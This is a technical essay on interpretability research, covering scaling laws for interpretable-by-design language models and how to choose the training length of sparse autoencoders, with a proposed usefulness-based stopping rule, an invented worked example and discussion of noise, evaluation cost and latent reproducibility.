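Guide Labs trained models of many sizes across three orders of magnitude of compute, using both this design and an ordinary left-to-right one. Its paper *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all four measures improved with compute in both designs. For Steerling-8B, three of the measures were close to the values predicted from smaller models. The prediction was less accurate for the fourth, independence loss, which turned out better than predicted.

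The company also fitted each measure to the number of parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$ separately:

$$m = m_\infty \pm \left(\frac{a}{P^{r}} + \frac{b}{D^{s}}\right)$$

Here $m_\infty$ is the value that the measure approaches as both grow, and $a$, $b$, $r$ and $s$ are fitted constants. The formula explained 62 to 94% of the variation between checkpoints, compared with 49 to 75% for compute alone. Concept loss and independence loss depended mostly on model size, while alignment depended mostly on the amount of data. Someone who cares most about whether concepts match their labels would therefore train a smaller model for longer.

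Madsen and colleagues measured both loss and interpretability at several training lengths. They gave each checkpoint its own learning-rate decay so that the lengths could be compared fairly. But none of the four measures tests a use of the concepts, such as steering the model's output, so the study doesn't show whether the concepts become more useful as the loss improves.

Improvement on the first two measures mainly shows that training improved what the loss targets and that the improvement carried over to new text. Independence loss is also hard to compare between models, because its formula doesn't adjust for the size of $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$. Halving every number in $\hat{k}$ would cut the loss to a quarter without making the two parts any more independent. Concept contribution counts unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. If labelled concepts supplied 10% of an output score,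 unlabelled ones 80% and the remainder 10%, the measure would be 0.9, although a person could read only a tenth of the explanation. Alignment is the most convincing of the four because no term in the loss trains it directly.

A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* worried that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The design largely addresses this worry because the concepts' contributions are part of the output score. But it can't guarantee that a concept represents only what its label describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Training partly on the correct labels instead of the model's own predictions is meant to limit such leakage, but none of the four measures tests for it directly.

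The small language model that Korznikov and colleagues built to test transcoders is also interpretable by design. Its neurons scored 0.866 on automated interpretability, while those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605, so models with equal loss can differ greatly in interpretability. The researchers released copies saved at every tenth of the model's training but report the interpretability score only for the finished version.

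## How should the length of a training run be chosen?

Most researchers fix the length of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) training run before it starts, using a default, a scaling law or an earlier paper's training budget. Others train until the loss is flat. These rules don't measure whether the SAE is becoming more useful, and nobody appears to have published a stopping rule for SAEs that does. Existing benchmarks make such a rule possible, although scoring the checkpoints can take more computing time than training the SAE.

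### Defaults, scaling laws and plateaus

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe gives 200,000 steps as a reasonable default. With batches of 4,096, that is about 819 million activations. This comes to 50,000 per latent in an SAE with 16,384 latents but only about 780 in one with a million, so the right length may depend on the SAE's width as well as its use.

In 2024, Anthropic varied the number of training steps according to scaling laws, and the recipe it published in January 2025 has no default length. A length taken from a scaling law is a good choice only if a lower loss means a more useful sparse autoencoder (SAE), and if the trend in small runs continues in large ones. The 2025 recipe raises the sparsity penalty steadily over the whole run, so researchers have to decide the length in advance. If they stop halfway, the penalty has reached only half its final strength, and the SAE will probably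 have more active latents than they wanted.

Gao and colleagues trained some of their SAEs until the error changed by less than a small tolerance. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, also looked for a plateau when training TopK SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting model. They had 2.39 billion activation vectors from 40 years of weather data, and the loss leveled off only after training on at least 20 years' worth, or about 1.2 billion vectors. They kept the learning rate constant and noted that a different rate might change this figure.

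A flat loss is a good reason to stop if the other measures that matter have levelled off too. In the weather SAEs, some of the sparsest dictionaries still had many dead latents at the end of training. The best single-latent detectors of tropical cyclones came from SAEs with 2,048 or 4,096 latents rather than wider ones. MacMillan and Ouellette compared cyclone detection across widths and sparsity levels but not across training lengths, so a shorter run might have produced equally good detectors.

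### Borrowed budgets

Later papers also train SAEs on 500 million tokens, the number Karvonen and colleagues used for SAEBench. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) and *C²R* (2026) both test new training methods on SAEs with 65,536 latents and this number of tokens. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) follows a public recipe that uses the same number for SAEs with 131,072 latents, although it uses the SAEs only to help interpret directions found by another method.

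Copying a training length from earlier work makes sense when comparing methods, because length then can't explain differences in results. Comparisons are harder to interpret when lengths differ. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, evaluates SAEs trained on 50 million tokens alongside Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 4 to 16 billion, which is 80 to 320 times as many. But a common length is only fair if the methods learn at similar speeds, and it may not suit any particular use.

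*Aligned Training* uses less compute to compare methods by running its main comparisons at 50 million tokens, then checking the result against the SAEBench SAEs in a further experiment at 500 million. The new method still reconstructed activations better at the longer length.

Other recent papers use very different training lengths. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) trains for 7,000 steps, or about 29 million tokens, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a billion tokens. The table lists published lengths from shortest to longest.

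| Source | Width | Activations or tokens | Per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shaped SAEs* | 16,000 to 33,000 | 29 million | 1,750 to 875 |
| *Aligned Training*, main comparisons | 4,000 to 65,000 | 50 million | 12,200 to 760 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 4,000 to 65,000 | 500 million | 122,000 to 7,600 |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* and *C²R* | 65,000 | 500 million | 7,600 |
| *Your LLM, Your Style* | 131,000 | 500 million | 3,800 |
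| Anthropic, 2024 default | 131,000 | 819 million | 6,250 |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 65,000 | 1 billion | 15,300 |
| MacMillan and Ouellette, to reach the plateau | 2,000 to 16,000 | at least 1.2 billion | 580,000 to 73,000 |
| Chanin, longer runs | 33,000 | 1.5 billion | 45,800 |
| *Gemma Scope*, narrowest | 16,000 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| *Gemma Scope*, widest | 1 million | 16 billion | 15,300 |
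| Gao and colleagues, largest | 16 million | 40 billion | 2,400 |

The amount of training per latent varies several hundredfold, only partly because of differences in width. Training runs for SAEs with about 16,000 latents ranged from 29 million to 4 billion tokens. In Koriagin and colleagues' replay experiment, an SAE of that width barely improved in reconstruction after 640 million activations. If the same held for Gemma 2, the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs trained for about six times as long as reconstruction required, though they may have improved in other ways.

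### Published guidance

Ghosh and colleagues give the closest published advice on usefulness. They recommend matching the scale of training to the intended use, and checking reproducibility when researchers treat individual latents as "scientific objects". They don't say how small a gain must be to justify stopping.

Stopping rules based on the learned features exist for other methods. *Compute Less to Get More* (Lederer and Guadarrama, 2014) proposed one for Sparse Filtering, an older way of learning features for image classification. It reported that performance was related to spectral properties of the feature matrix, which describe how evenly the features spread over different directions. Stopping early by this criterion made classification considerably faster and more accurate. The criterion doesn't transfer directly to SAEs, because nobody has shown that the same properties predict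 how useful an SAE's latents are.

### A rule based on usefulness

The following rule combines methods that SAE researchers already use separately. Nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. Name the use, choose one main measure for it, and set minimum scores on any other measures that matter. Decide the smallest gain per doubling of training that would be worth its cost.
2. Train SAEs from several random seeds, and estimate how much the gain varies between them.
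3. Save a checkpoint each time the training length doubles.
4. Before scoring a checkpoint, finish its learning-rate decay on a separate branch, so that each score belongs to a completed run.
5. Stop after two doublings in a row that each bring less than the smallest worthwhile gain.
6. Keep the SAE from just before those two doublings.
7. Compare it with the longest-trained SAE on tasks that played no part in the choice.

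The smallest worthwhile gain depends on how else the compute could be used, such as training a wider SAE or the same SAE on another layer. Each doubling of the run also takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before, so it should have to produce a larger gain. If a gain of 0.005 barely justifies 100 million extra tokens, the next 200 million should produce at least 0.010. A fixed threshold for each doubling is simpler, but it increasingly favours longer training because the gain required per token keeps falling.

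Scoring a checkpoint each time the number of training tokens doubles requires few evaluations. A run of 1.6 billion tokens needs only six scored checkpoints if the first is at 50 million, whereas Chanin took 28 for each run of 1.5 billion.

The branches work only if the rest of the recipe doesn't depend on the final length. That holds for TopK SAEs and for the SAEBench recipe, which finishes raising the sparsity penalty early in the run. Anthropic's 2025 recipe does depend on the final length, so each length would need its own run.

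### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants latents that detect concepts and scores a BatchTopK SAE by its average probing accuracy. Doubling the length of the training run is worthwhile only if it raises that accuracy by at least 0.005. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tokens | Score | Gain from the last doubling | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.740 | | |
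| 100 million | 0.755 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 200 million | 0.759 | 0.004 | No |
| 400 million | 0.760 | 0.001 | No |

The rule stops the run at 400 million tokens and keeps the SAE saved at 100 million. The two doublings after that add 0.005 in total. That gain would have been just enough to justify one doubling, but here it takes two, which quadruple the amount of training.

Finding this out requires training on many more than 100 million tokens. If each branch decays the learning rate over the last 20% of its length, the branches start at 40, 80, 160 and 320 million tokens and add 10, 20, 40 and 80 million. The main run has to reach only 320 million, so the total is 470 million. The researcher had used 110 million by the time the 100-million SAE was complete, so confirming that 100 million was enough took another 360 million. Training the four lengths separately would have taken 750 million.

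The rule uses 70 million more tokens than a single run of 400 million, but it saves 300 million on each later SAE that can use the shorter length. With three seeds, it uses about a billion extra tokens, which the researcher recovers after four more SAEs. The saving depends on the same length suiting those later SAEs, and the earlier evidence from different layers and models is a reason to check this occasionally.

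The rule saves nothing for someone who needs only one SAE. The 400-million SAE already exists and scores slightly higher, so there is no reason to discard it unless another measure has got worse. The rule is mainly useful for choosing a length for a series of runs.

### Noise and false plateaus

The gain from one doubling to the next can be smaller than the noise in the score. Different seeds give different scores, but much of that difference may affect neighbouring checkpoints of the same run equally. It is therefore better to calculate the gain within each seed and then average. If the gains from $S$ seeds have mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $s_g$, a 95% confidence interval is

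$$\bar g \pm t\,\frac{s_g}{\sqrt{S}}$$

where $t$ depends on the number of seeds and is 4.30 for three.

Suppose the gain of 0.004 in the example was the average of three seeds, with gains of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005. The interval runs from about 0.0015 to 0.0065, so the true gain could still be above 0.005. Ruling that out would take seven seeds with the same spread. The next gain, 0.001, is easier to judge because its upper limit with three seeds is only 0.0035.

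The choice of measure also affects how many seeds the stopping rule needs. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each and calculated 34 scores at several checkpoints. Only seven scores showed differences between the four designs that were clearly larger than chance would produce. Four of these were reconstruction measures, two came from the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, and one came from RAVEL. On several other scores, including the original sparse probing with one latent, a different design ranked first for each seed. A stopping rule based on one of those scores would mostly respond to noise.

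Even in the better probing test, which uses five latents, the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by 0.008 for the difference to be reliable, so a gain of 0.005 could come from evaluation noise alone. By Chanin's formula, evaluating each SAE three times lowers that threshold to just under 0.005.

Waiting for two small gains in a row protects against stopping because of one unlucky score. Suppose training is still improving the score by 0.010 per doubling, and the measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.004. A single measured gain then has an 11% chance of falling below 0.005, but the chance that two in a row will do so is at most about 1%.

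Starting the checks too early can end a run too soon, even with more seeds or a second doubling. In OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE, the latents that detect concepts began to develop after about 10 billion tokens. If the score for these latents had been flat at the start, a rule that first checked at 50 million tokens could have stopped the run at 200 million. The first checkpoint should therefore come later for a wider SAE. Many SAEBench scores neared their final values at 50 million tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per latent. That ratio gives a cautious first checkpoint for SAEs of moderate width, but for 16 million latents it would put the first checkpoint at 50 billion tokens, more than OpenAI's whole run.

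An SAE can reach a true plateau and still be poor. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with 256 known features. Under unfavourable settings, they reached a very low reconstruction error although only a small minority of the features had a closely matching latent of their own. When the main runs continued for twice as many updates, the share of matched features stayed flat. If a score is flat but poor, it is more useful to change the sparsity or the design than to keep training. This is one reason to set a minimum score before training starts.

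### When the measures disagree

Averaging the SAEBench measures isn't an option, for the reason given earlier, so the rule has to cope with disagreement between them. This is likely to be a bigger problem for checkpoints of one run than for different designs, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the measures ranked them fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average was only 0.08, and even the sparse probing rankings with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

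One way to handle this is to use the main measure to choose when to stop and the others only as limits. For example, someone who wants latents that are easy to describe might use automated interpretability as the main measure and require an absorption score of at least 0.5. For the wide ReLU SAE on Pythia-160M described earlier, that limit would have allowed training on 50 million activations but ruled out 500 million, regardless of the interpretability score.

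If an SAE has two important uses that favour different training lengths, the simplest answer is to keep two checkpoints. An SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B has about 300 million weights and takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, so a second copy needs little storage.

### The cost of evaluation

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to take one to two hours per SAE. The software's current documentation lists 115 minutes per SAE, plus 177 minutes of one-time setup. These times are for SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

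The invented example has four checkpoints and, with three seeds, 12 SAEs to score:

| Evaluation | Minutes per SAE | Setup, minutes | Total for 12 SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 5 | 25 | 1.4 hours |
| Automated interpretability | 9 | 0 | 1.8 hours |
| Absorption | 26 | 33 | 5.8 hours |
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 | 9.8 hours |
| Whole suite | 115 | 177 | 26 hours |

Chanin's runs of 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours each on an H100, a much faster chip. At that speed, the three seeds in the example would need about 11 hours of training. Running the whole suite on every checkpoint could therefore take as much GPU time as the training, or more. In Chanin's audit, scoring 244 checkpoints took 500 to 650 H100-hours, while training the 16 SAEs took about 84.

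Deciding what the SAE will be used for first reduces the testing needed. Someone who wants to detect concepts can run only the probing test at each doubling, then run the slower tests on two SAEs, the one the rule selects and the one trained longest. If the SAE must also reach minimum scores on the slower tests, testing these two is enough to check that before settling on a length. A main test that takes five minutes can also be repeated to reduce noise.

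### Overfitting to the benchmark

Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint tends to select one whose score was raised by chance. Suppose 28 checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is Chanin's figure for repeated evaluations of sparse probing with one latent. On average, the highest score will be about 0.018 above the true value. With four checkpoints, the excess is still about 0.009. The rule partly avoids this problem because it is based on small gains instead of the best score.

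A more serious problem is that the chosen length may suit only the benchmark's tasks, which mostly cover common concepts. If the model will be used for rare concepts, the tasks should include some, even if that means labelling a new dataset.

As a further check, a researcher could divide the 113 probing datasets into two groups, choose the training length with one and test it on the unused tasks in the other. Related datasets should go in the same group, because otherwise the second group would largely repeat the first. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) similarly uses a separate set of 10,000 tokens to choose the training settings and development data to choose the strength of interventions, without using the test results for either decision.

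In the invented example, the 400-million SAE leads by 0.005 on the tasks used for the choice. If it led by 0.015 on the second, unused group of tasks, the plateau would be specific to the first group, and the researcher should use the longer run and perhaps continue it. The second group would then no longer be an independent test, so a final claim about the SAE's quality would need a third set of tasks.

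### SAEs for public use

Teams that release SAEs for others can't plan for only one use. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and training them took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Researchers have since used them for purposes including classification, steering and studies of absorption.

The number of users also changes what counts as a worthwhile gain. Suppose a doubling costs $c$, and a one-point improvement in the score is worth $v$ to each of $M$ users. The smallest worthwhile gain is then

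$$g_{\min} = \frac{c}{Mv}$$

If one user would need a gain of 0.005, a collection with 100 such users would need only 0.00005. No SAEBench measure can detect a difference that small. The rule will therefore be of little help in deciding when to stop training a public collection, and the length of the run will usually depend on the available budget.

A long run is easier to justify here, but it isn't better for every user, because some measures get worse with training. Publishing finished SAEs from runs of several lengths would let users choose. Anyone working with Gemma-2-2B can already try a stopping rule on the public SAEBench checkpoints. The only training needed is to finish the learning-rate decay on the earlier ones.

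Developers should at least state how long they trained their SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* lists a budget of 8.2 billion tokens for some of the several collections of Pythia SAEs from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, but reports that one TopK release has no stated budget. McDougall and colleagues don't give token totals for Gemma Scope 2 either. Without this information, users can't tell whether a weak result might come from too little training.

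### When a single latent is the finding

When researchers plan to cite individual latents as evidence about the studied model, the rule's main measure should instead be the share of latents that closely match a latent in a separately trained SAE, both in direction and in the text on which they fire. Measuring this requires at least two runs from different random starts, compared at each doubling.

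The choice of measure can considerably change how long a training run should be. After 50 million activations, most benchmark scores of Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had nearly levelled off, but the latents were still changing. That might have been a reasonable point to stop for someone training a classifier, but anyone planning to cite latents should have kept training.

A high average still doesn't show that a particular latent is reliable. Before citing a latent, a researcher can check whether it fires on the same kinds of text at the last two checkpoints of the same run. This takes almost no extra work and catches latents whose meaning is still changing. The researcher can then look for the latent in several new runs of the chosen length.

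This test is more convincing with more new runs. A latent that appears in half of all runs has a 25% chance of appearing in both of two new runs, a 13% chance of appearing in all of three and a 3% chance of appearing in all of five. A latent that appears in 95% of runs has an 86% chance of appearing in all of three and a 77% chance of appearing in all of five. Three new runs are therefore a reasonable minimum for an important claim, and reporting how many contained the latent is better than requiring that all of them do. Three runs of 400 million tokens each would take about 10 hours at the speed of Chanin's longer runs.

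If agreement between runs has stopped rising and the latent still has no match, more training of the same kind probably won't produce one, as Gerasimov and colleagues' longest runs suggest. The researcher could try a more reproducible design, or describe the group of directions the runs share instead of the single latent.
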